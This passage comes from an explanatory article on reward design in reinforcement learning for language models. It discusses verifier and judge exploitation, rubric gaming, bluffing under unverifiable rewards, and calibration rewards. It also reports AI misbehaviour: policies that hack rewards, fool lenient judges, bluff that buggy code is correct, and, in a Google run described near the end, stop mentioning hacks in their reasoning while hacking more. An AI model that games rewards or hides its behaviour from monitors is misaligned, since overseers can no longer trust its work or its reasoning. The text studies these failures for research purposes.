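The second term, hack bias, is never negative, and it increases with q because hacks contribute to the update in proportion to their share of accepted responses. The first term, leakage, is positive if the changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones also favour hacks over correct responses. When leakage is negative, it can outweigh hack bias and make hacks less common. In the trick example, the policy can't control which of its ordinary attempts succeed, so s_G equals s_N, leakage is zero, and hack bias alone makes the trick spread.

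Hacks that start out rare therefore don't always become dominant. In a simulation with a simple policy, correctness fell throughout training when hacks initially made up half of the accepted responses, rose and then fell when they made up 30%, and kept rising when they made up 10%.

### Why can't the training data reveal the errors?

The same verifier could give identical rewards in two cases, one where every accepted response is correct and another where some are hacks. Training would then produce the same attempts, updates and final parameters in both, so any alarm based only on these records would go off equally often.

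Moya and colleagues extend this argument to attempts to fix the problem. If we swapped the labels "correct" and "hack", an update that reduced hacks would instead reduce correct responses, yet the training records would look the same. Therefore, no method that relies only on those records can guarantee that it will reduce hacks without reducing correct responses. This limit also applies to regularisation, which restricts how the policy changes but adds no information about correctness.

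The result rules out a guarantee, but people can still find errors by using what they know about the task. For example, an engineer can see that a program just returns memorised test outputs, even when the verifier's rewards don't show it.

An audit supplies this kind of information by determining whether an accepted response is really correct. Making the audited hacks less probable could also make correct responses less probable, because the same parameters produce both. Moya and colleagues therefore remove the part of the correction that would change the overall pass rate. The remaining correction moves probability from hacks to correct responses. It must outweigh the pressure from the verifier's reward, and the audits must be representative of the hacks the policy produces.

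In one experiment, a small language model had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint with the right ending but a wrong beginning. After ordinary GRPO, 99.4% of responses to new problems passed the verifier, but only 2.2% were correct. Auditing a quarter of the accepted responses raised the share of correct responses to 95.2%, and auditing all of them raised it to 97.2%.

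The conditions were favourable, since the researchers had planted a single, common hack and the audits were always right. Large training runs would also need many audits. If the verifier had accepted half of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts, auditing a quarter of the accepted attempts would have required about 660,000 checks.

### How do policies exploit a learned judge?

DeepSeek saw reward hacking when it trained with a reward model for helpfulness. The reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces programming problems fell. DeepSeek had already tried to prevent some common biases by comparing each pair of training responses four times in random order and keeping preferred and rejected responses similar in length.

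The developers therefore limited preference rewards to the last 400 steps of R1's training. *DeepSeek-R1* says that reliable reward models are hard to build for tasks such as writing, and that scaling up pure reinforcement learning for these tasks is still an open problem.

A general-purpose language model can also act as the judge, but some judges accept responses with no real content, and training can then reinforce those responses. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) cites earlier work in which empty symbols and nonsense passed as correct answers to mathematics problems. In its own experiments, such weaknesses persisted even with advanced techniques during judging, but training the judge on additional examples greatly reduced them.

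### What can replace a short answer?

Many questions in medicine, science and engineering have no short answer that a program can compare with a key. Developers have tried several other rewards, each of which measures something different:

| Reward | What the number measures | How a policy can game it |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice check | Whether the chosen option is right | Guess, eliminate options or work backwards from them |
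| Model judge with a reference answer | Whether the judge thinks the final answer matches the reference | Write answers that confuse the judge |
| Rubric | The weighted share of listed criteria that a judge considers met | Mention everything on the list, however vaguely |
| Rule combined with a reward model | The rule's verdict, adjusted by the reward model's score | Adopt a style that the reward model favours |
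| Self-verification | The share of requirements that the model judges it has met | Become a more lenient judge |

### Multiple choice and reference answers

Converting questions to multiple choice makes answers easy to check, but it changes the task. When Aggarwal and colleagues removed the options from mathematics and engineering questions, leading models' scores fell by 10–20%. Some drop is natural, since a model can no longer guess from a short list. But they also saw one model use the options to work backwards to the right answer, then make false assumptions when it had to derive the answer itself.

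They then trained Qwen3-4B-Base on three sets of questions covering the same subjects. One set required multiple-choice answers, another numbers, and the third mathematical objects such as equations, matrices or sets. GPQA Diamond is a multiple-choice test, yet multiple-choice training raised the score only from 18.1% to 29.3%. Training on numbers raised it to 43.5%, and training on mathematical objects to 43.6%. The multiple-choice set was the largest of the three, so a lack of questions doesn't explain its poor result.

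For the mathematical objects, GPT-OSS-120B compared each response with a reference answer. The same model had written the roughly 249,000 problems and their reference answers, and a problem was kept only if at least five of eight attempts agreed. If the model made the same mistake repeatedly, training would reward that mistake.

| Starting model | GPQA Diamond before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
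| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 27.4% | 39.7% | 12.3 points |
| OctoThinker-8B-Long-Base | 11.7% | 33.6% | 21.9 points |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 18.1% | 43.6% | 25.5 points |
| Qwen3-4B in thinking mode | 53.7% | 57.5% | 3.8 points |

The two largest gains came from models that started below the 25% expected from guessing, so part of the improvement probably came from giving usable answers more often. The model that could already reason gained much less. Polaris-4B, which other developers had trained from the same model on different data, scored almost as high, at 57.3%. The results show that training with a model judge can be useful, but not that it is much better for GPQA than the alternatives.

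The quality of the judge made a large difference on problems with complicated answers. Averaged over all the tests, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 13.3% before training and 31.8% after training with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Training with a rule-based checker raised the score only to 16.3%, and training with a smaller model trained specifically to check answers lowered it to 9.5%. On a set of disputed cases, that smaller judge had agreed with human annotators 83% of the time, and GPT-OSS-120B 95%. Aggarwal and colleagues didn't establish which of the smaller judge's errors caused the drop. On a training set with mostly numerical answers, all three checkers gave similar results.

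A model can also game a judge by writing long answers. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that weaker judges may accept overly long but wrong answers to factual questions.

### Rubrics

A rubric lists what a good response should contain, with a weight for each item. Suppose a rubric for a question about a painkiller gives 5 points for the correct dose, 3 for a warning about stomach bleeding and 2 for advice on when to see a doctor. If a judge thinks a response meets only the first and last criteria, the response scores 0.7. Experts can write such lists even when no single answer is correct. HealthBench, for example, uses criteria written by physicians to grade medical conversations.

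In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions with automatically generated rubrics. They used either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). Every 25 steps, a panel of three leading models checked the criteria that the trained model had newly earned credit for.

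With the weak judge, the share of new credits that the whole panel rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Both judges mistakenly gave credit when a response met only part of a criterion, implied something without stating it, or merely mentioned the right topic.

Scores on HealthBench, which the researchers used only for testing, support the panel's findings. The model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong judge kept improving.

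A better judge doesn't fix a poor rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, a panel of three models preferred the trained model's response on 85.8% of prompts when using the rubric. When the same panel judged overall quality without the rubric, it preferred the starting model's response on 78.4%. The trained model's responses were more complete but less accurate and much less concise. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded including something, and only 9% rewarded verified correctness or leaving something out. HealthBench's physician-written criteria also lean toward inclusion, at 76% to 23%, so expert-written rubrics may reduce the problem but not remove it.

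These comparisons depend on model judges, which may share biases, and each setting had only one training run. Still, a simple failure to apply the rubric can't easily explain the reversal, because the same judges produced both results.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to tell, without consulting a panel, when to stop training. They gave the policy the rubric, let it write responses, and measured how much less probable those responses were without the rubric. As the policy learned the rubric's criteria, the gap shrank. In all four main runs, the gap closely tracked the panel's reward, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. This is consistent with the result of Moya and colleagues, which rules out a guarantee for all possible errors but not a signal that often works in practice.

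Other researchers try to make rubrics harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out randomly chosen criteria at each step, and *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) add known biases to a judge to identify when a policy begins to exploit them (*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*).

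### HERO

Tao and colleagues' method, HERO, combines a rule with a reward model. The rule sorts attempts into accepted and rejected, and the reward model ranks the attempts within each set. With the allowed range set to 0.05, rejected attempts score between −0.05 and 0.05 and accepted ones between 0.95 and 1.05. A rejected answer therefore can't score higher than an accepted one, however persuasive it is, and a group of attempts still produces an update when all of them fail. HERO also gives more weight to problems where the reward model's scores vary widely.

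The table shows the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base after a short round of supervised fine-tuning and then training on 2,000 problems.

| Training problems | Test problems | Reward model only | Rule only | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | Easy to check | 56.4% | 58.3% | 62.0% |
| Easy to check | Hard to check | 54.6% | 57.1% | 66.3% |
| Hard to check | Easy to check | 55.1% | 47.4% | 56.8% |
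| Hard to check | Hard to check | 53.7% | 54.2% | 56.5% |

Ranking rejected attempts helped more than ranking accepted ones, perhaps because some of the rejected answers were correct or nearly correct. HERO is also easiest to exploit when it ranks rejected attempts. If the rule rejects a whole group, the reward model alone determines which attempts to reinforce, and GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation would magnify small differences between the reward model's scores.

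The size of the improvement is uncertain because a language model graded the hard-to-check problems and the gains depended on the starting model. With a second starting model, OctoThinker-8B, HERO's lead over the better alternative was 2.0 to 2.3 points after training on easy-to-check problems and 3.7 to 5.6 points after training on hard-to-check ones. When trained on easy-to-check problems, OctoThinker-8B did worse with HERO than with the rule alone on one of the two hard-to-check tests.

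### Can a model check its own work?

*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) turns each prompt into a checklist and uses the share of items met as a "soft" reward. The researchers tested it on IFEval, whose prompts include requirements such as a length limit or a forbidden word. A program can check these exactly, so they could compare the judge's rewards with the correct ones.

Checklists made the judge's task easier. When GPT-OSS-120B had to decide whether a response met all its requirements, it recognised only 55% of the responses that did. When it checked one requirement at a time, it recognised 86% of the requirements that were met. It wrongly approved about 29% of failures in both cases. However, a checklist can give partial credit to a response that is missing an essential item.

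With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, training raised IFEval accuracy from 73.9% to 85.0%, close to the 88.9% achieved with exact rule-based rewards. When a fixed copy of the starting model was the judge, accuracy didn't improve.

Results were worse when the policy judged its own answers during training. The policy and the judge shared parameters, so training could raise the reward by making the judge more lenient. Accuracy fell to 55.1% after 400 steps, which is consistent with a judge that had learned to accept almost every answer.

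To prevent this, Dash and colleagues also trained the model to judge labelled examples correctly, penalised it for approving items in responses that had failed overall, and took several votes on each item. With these safeguards, accuracy reached 77.0% after 100 steps. Like Moya and colleagues' audits, the labelled examples supply information that the policy's own rewards can't. The experiment tested instruction-following, so it doesn't show that a model can judge its own answers in medicine or law.

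### How far can outcome rewards extend?

Skills often carry over from one field to another, which is the strongest argument for using outcome rewards beyond mathematics. HERO did best on hard-to-check problems after training on easy-to-check ones. Dash and colleagues trained only on instruction-following, yet accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 35.7% to 40.0% with the stronger judge. Developers may therefore not need a reliable reward in every field where they want a model to improve.

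Aggarwal and colleagues found that judges worked better when trained on responses from the policy they would later assess than when trained on other models' responses. *DeepSeek-R1* argues that reinforcement learning could eventually solve any task that a verifier can assess reliably, even if the task is very hard for people. It suggests that some checks could involve physical experiments with chemical or biological reagents.

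However, most evidence of transfer comes from mathematics, science questions with known answers and instructions that a program can check. In open-ended medicine, even a strong judge rewarded responses that the same panel considered worse when it judged without the rubric. Aggarwal and colleagues also found that the judge needs to be substantially more capable than the policy, which is a problem for developers training the most capable models. A reference answer makes judging easier, but someone has to supply a correct one.

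The results support long training runs when reference answers are reliable and the judge rarely accepts wrong answers. For open-ended expert work, they support shorter runs with regular checks by people or independent judges who don't rely on the same rubric.

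## What happens to qualities that the reward does not measure?

Even a perfect checker scores only the final answer. Users also want a model to admit when it is unsure, respond without needless delay and write reasoning they can follow. An outcome reward does not measure these qualities, so they can get worse while accuracy improves.

### Why guessing pays

Suppose a model has a 5% chance of getting a question right. If a right answer earns 1, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0, guessing earns 0.05 more on average than admitting ignorance. In a group of eight attempts with one lucky guess, three wrong guesses and four admissions of ignorance, GRPO gives the lucky guess an advantage of +2.65 and each of the other seven attempts −0.38, so admitting ignorance is penalized as much as guessing wrong.

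A penalty L for wrong answers changes the calculation. If the model is right with probability p, an answer earns p − (1−p)L on average. This beats the 0 for "I don't know" only when

p > L / (1 + L)

The model should answer when its chance of being right is above 50% if L = 1, or above 75% if L = 3. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) identifies this as Chow's rule, a 1970 result about when a classifier should decline to answer.

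The rule works well only if the model can tell which questions it is likely to get wrong. If it can't, p is just its average accuracy, and the best policy is to answer everything or nothing. Bottman and Oblomkov tested such a penalty on grade-school math with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that initially got 70.1% of its answers right. At that accuracy, Chow's rule favors abstaining once L exceeds about 2.3. In two runs with a penalty of about 9, the model ended up saying "I don't know" to almost every problem, including the many it could have solved. In one run with a penalty of about 3, it kept answering, probably because its accuracy rose during training.

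### When does training teach a model to bluff?

Bottman and Oblomkov also studied claims that a checker can't confirm. Tests can show that a program has a bug, but not that it has none. In their main code task, a model reads a Python function and answers either "BUGGY", with an input on which the function fails, or "CORRECT". The model receives a reward of r if a program confirms that the input makes the function fail, and b whenever it answers "CORRECT", even if that answer is a bluff about a buggy function. Each buggy function thus stands for one whose bug the tests miss.

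Before reinforcement learning, one 3-billion-parameter coding model found a working input in 73.5% of its attempts to show a bug. If the reward for a bluff (b) and the reward for a working input (r) are both 1, a bluff earns 1 and an honest attempt earns 0.735 on average. In a group with four of each, the mean reward is about 0.87, so bluffs get an average advantage of +0.13 and honest attempts get −0.13. Honest attempts earn more on average only if their success rate (p) times r exceeds b, so r has to be more than about 1.36 times b. Dividing by the group's standard deviation would move this threshold, but Bottman and Oblomkov only subtract the mean.

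They tested this prediction in seven conditions, using logic puzzles, code and the math problems above. They counted a run as collapsed if the model gave the honest response to at most 20% of the relevant test problems. No run with pr/b above 1 collapsed. Some runs slightly below 1 also avoided collapse, because practice raised p before the honest attempts disappeared. To check this explanation, they replaced the checker with a lottery that rewarded honest attempts at random, at the model's starting success rate, so improving did not increase the reward. In nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, five runs with the real checker avoided collapse, two were undecided and two collapsed. All nine lottery runs collapsed.

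Rewarding honest attempts too much causes the opposite error. When pr/b was 3, two code models called only 45% and 52% of correct functions correct after 100 training steps, down from 80% and 74%. When the ratio is only just above 1, training on correct functions reinforces the answer "CORRECT", and the models then give it for buggy functions too. At a ratio of 1.25, honesty on buggy functions fell nearly to zero before it began to recover.

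The collapsed models could still tell the cases apart internally, but their outputs no longer showed the difference. On the logic puzzles, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a simple classifier to the model's internal activity before reinforcement learning and did not refit it afterward. In ten collapsed models, the classifier still ranked a random pair of puzzles, one of each kind, in the right order 92–99% of the time.

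One remedy is to reward honest attempts generously until the model gets better at them, then lower the reward. On the harder logic puzzles, three runs that began this way ended 78–82% honest, compared with 20–47% for three runs that used the lower reward from the start. All these models had at most 3.8 billion parameters. The researchers estimated the thresholds from the nearest ratios at which runs collapsed or survived, and they tested most of those ratios only once. The formula is therefore better supported as a warning sign than as a precise setting for large models.

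### Does imitating correct attempts make a model overconfident?

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, answers it gives with 80% confidence should be right 80% of the time. Researchers often measure calibration by grouping answers with similar confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. This average, called the expected calibration error, is 0 for a perfectly calibrated model.

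Rejection-sampling fine-tuning trains a model only on its correct solutions. *EPICAR* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) argues that this makes the model overconfident, because it never learns to tell its correct reasoning from its faulty reasoning. The paper's method, EpiCaR, keeps this training but also uses the incorrect solutions, in a second task where the model learns to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether a given solution is correct. The probability of "yes" then serves as the model's confidence.

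They compared EpiCaR with *STaR*, which trains only on successes, over three rounds on MATH:

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after STaR | Calibration error before | After STaR | After EpiCaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-3B | 7.6% | 7.4% | 0.376 | 0.382 | 0.108 |
| Llama-3-8B | 13.3% | 13.5% | 0.496 | 0.494 | 0.415 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 41.4% | 38.2% | 0.101 | 0.124 | 0.297 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 40.7% | 43.2% | 0.093 | 0.273 | 0.137 |
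| Qwen-3-8B | 45.9% | 49.5% | 0.196 | 0.179 | 0.131 |

Yeom and colleagues describe a substantial loss of calibration, but their results clearly show one only for Qwen-3-4B. The larger Qwen model became slightly better calibrated. STaR hardly changed the Llama models' accuracy, so their results provide little evidence of how successful training affects confidence. Even Qwen-3-4B got better at assigning higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones. Its confidence was too high overall, which is easier to correct afterwards than confidence unrelated to whether an answer is right.

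EpiCaR's results are also mixed. It made the smallest Qwen model's calibration much worse. Its best figure, for Llama-3-3B, is less impressive than it looks. That model was right only 8.6% of the time after training, so always reporting zero confidence would have given an error of 0.086.

### A reward for truthful confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, change the reward itself. Their method, RLCR, asks the model for an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. If c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

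c − (q − c)²

The squared term is the Brier score, which weather forecasters have long used. With full confidence, the reward is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. With 50% confidence, the rewards are 0.75 and −0.25.

If the answer is right with probability p, the average reward is

p − p(1−q)² − (1−p)q²

The slope of this expression with respect to q is 2(p − q), so the average reward is highest when q equals p. If p is 0.7, stating 70% confidence earns 0.49 on average, compared with 0.45 for stating 50% and 0.40 for claiming certainty. When the stated confidence is accurate, the average reward is p², which rises with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

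The reward needs both the correctness term and the Brier score. With the Brier score alone, a model could earn a perfect score by giving an obviously wrong answer with zero confidence. Some other measures of confidence would bring this problem back even with the reward for correctness. The logarithmic score, for example, adds the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual outcome. An answer with a truthful 50% confidence then earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0. The Brier penalty can't exceed 1, so a deliberately wrong answer never earns more on average than an answer with truthful confidence.

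Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on mathematics and on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs, so the model often lacked the information it needed.

| Training problems | Test problems | Accuracy, ordinary reward | Accuracy, RLCR | Calibration error before | Ordinary reward | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
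| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| HotpotQA | Six other sets | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Mathematics | Five other sets | 52.5% | 50.9% | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.25 |

With the ordinary reward, calibration improved on the kind of problem the model was trained on and got worse on others. The improvement probably came mostly from accuracy rising toward a stated confidence that was always near 100%, rather than from the model getting better at judging its own answers. On HotpotQA, a model that is right 63% of the time and always states 100% confidence has a calibration error of exactly 0.37. Its stated confidence also distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

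The comparison somewhat favours RLCR, because the other model had not been trained to state its confidence. But prompting that model to analyse its uncertainty first reduced its error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. RLCR's error was still just 0.09 without the analysis, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

A separate classifier is a stronger competitor to RLCR. Damani and colleagues trained a second model to predict whether the ordinary model's answers were right. Its calibration error was 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.10 on mathematics, about the same as RLCR's, and on mathematics it separated right answers from wrong ones better than RLCR did. But it requires running a second model of the same size. On unfamiliar questions, the RLCR model sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers.

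### Overthinking and the cost of brevity

A correct answer receives a reward of 1 whether the model writes 200 tokens or 20,000. If another round of checking catches one mistake in a thousand, the average reward rises slightly, with no penalty for the extra text. Outcome rewards therefore do little to prevent overthinking, which is reasoning at length about easy questions. GRPO's division by length separately favours long wrong answers. As R1-Zero's responses grew longer, the reward also could not distinguish useful reasoning from padding.

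A flat penalty on long responses, the obvious remedy, does the most harm on difficult problems. If a correct answer earns 1 and a long response loses 0.1, long reasoning is worthwhile only when it raises the chance of success by more than 10 percentage points. On an easy question, where it raises the chance from 98% to 99%, the penalty removes waste. On a hard one, where it raises the chance from 5% to 12%, the penalty also gives the short response a higher expected reward, although the long one is more than twice as likely to be right.

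The short-response version of Moonshot's Kimi k1.5 scored about 17 points lower on AIME than the long-reasoning version. AIME consists of hard competition problems, and the gap would probably be much smaller on easy ones.

### Mixing languages

*DeepSeek-R1* traces R1-Zero's mixing of English and Chinese to the base model, which had learned from text in several languages, especially those two. Switching languages doesn't affect whether the final answer matches the key, so the reward did not discourage it.

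R1's developers added a language-consistency reward, equal to the share of words in the chain of thought that are in the target language. If the target is English and 900 of 1,000 words are English, the attempt earns an extra 0.9. When they tested this reward on a distilled 7-billion-parameter model, mathematics scores stayed about the same and programming scores fell slightly. They accepted the drop in exchange for reasoning that people could read.

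Counting words in the target language is a crude measure of readability, since a text can be entirely in English and still be impossible to follow. Consistency in two languages also doesn't guarantee consistency in others. *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems in eight languages and found that it kept to the language of the question in English and Chinese but not in several of the others. The model had learned from R1's solutions, not from the language reward itself, so this is only indirect evidence about how well the reward works.

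### Adding several rewards together

DeepSeek added the language reward to the others, but a sum hides trade-offs between rewards. If the average of correctness plus language consistency rises from 1.5 to 1.6, accuracy may have risen by 10 percentage points with consistency unchanged, or fallen by 10 points while consistency rose by 20. Developers can tell which happened by recording each reward separately, but GRPO computes its update from the total alone.

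Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) show in *GDPO* that adding several rewards into one score loses information. Suppose a model makes two attempts and can earn one point for a correct answer and one for keeping within a length limit. The totals might be 0 and 1, 0 and 2, or 1 and 2. GRPO gives the two attempts advantages of −1 and +1 in all three cases, because it divides by the standard deviation. (The paper reports −0.71 and +0.71 because it computes the standard deviation slightly differently.) So when the other attempt scores 0, an attempt that meets both aims gets no more reinforcement than one that meets only one.

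Their method, GDPO, computes a separate advantage for each reward within the group, then adds the advantages together. A final step rescales the sums across the batch so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger. The next table applies both methods to an invented group of eight attempts and leaves out the final rescaling.

| Number of attempts | Correct | Within the length limit | Total reward | GRPO advantage | GDPO advantage |
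|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | 1 | +0.77 | +1.65 |
| 4 | no | yes | 1 | +0.77 | +0.62 |
| 3 | no | no | 0 | −1.29 | −1.38 |

GRPO reinforces a short wrong answer as strongly as the only correct one. GDPO favours the correct answer because correctness is rarer in this group and so has a smaller standard deviation.

Normalising each reward separately doesn't recover every distinction that is lost when rewards are added first. Suppose two of three attempts are correct but too long, and the third is short but wrong. All three have a total reward of 1, so GRPO gives them zero advantage. GDPO's advantages for correctness and length are exact opposites here, so they cancel when added with equal weights, although Liu and colleagues write that GDPO gives nonzero advantages in such a case.

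GDPO still reinforces short wrong answers in the example, though less strongly. The easier objective can dominate training because it provides a signal from the start. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, all eight attempts fail in 92% of groups, and only length distinguishes them. Giving length a small weight doesn't help GRPO in these groups, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight. A brevity bonus of 0.01 then has the same effect as a bonus of 1, and the model learns to give shorter wrong answers.

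GDPO applies the weights after normalisation, so they keep their effect. But Liu and colleagues found that models often kept favouring the easier reward unless the weights were very different, and sometimes even then. Making the easier reward conditional on the harder one worked better. In the example, if only correct attempts can earn the length bonus, no attempt earns it, so the correct attempt gets +2.65 and the seven wrong ones get −0.38 each.

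In a mathematics experiment with a length limit, the correctness reward began to fall after about 400 steps under GRPO but kept rising under GDPO. GDPO's accuracy on AIME was up to 6.3% higher for a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter R1 model and up to 2.3% higher for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, and more of its responses stayed short. Shorter responses therefore don't always mean lower accuracy, and some of the loss that seems to come from a length limit can come from how training combines the rewards.

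### When a penalty hides the behaviour

A reward term can also backfire because it measures the wrong thing. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking, or taking shortcuts to get the reward without doing the task properly, accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A model can avoid such a penalty by no longer taking shortcuts or by no longer writing about them, and only the second lets it keep the reward from the shortcuts.

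Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives measurements from a small run that was not part of any production model. During training, language about hacking became 61% less frequent, but features of the solutions that are associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

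If the 26% increase reflects the true number of hacks, every 100 hacks at the start had become 126 by the end. Hacks that the model did not mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. Anyone who judged the run by how often the model wrote about hacking would have seen a large improvement, although hacking had become more common and harder to detect.

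Google also examined a comparable run in which the part of the system that assigned the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which supports the view that the penalty had made the model stop mentioning it. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. For R1, by contrast, DeepSeek's harmlessness reward covered the reasoning as well as the final summary, though its helpfulness reward considered only the summary, to interfere less with the reasoning.
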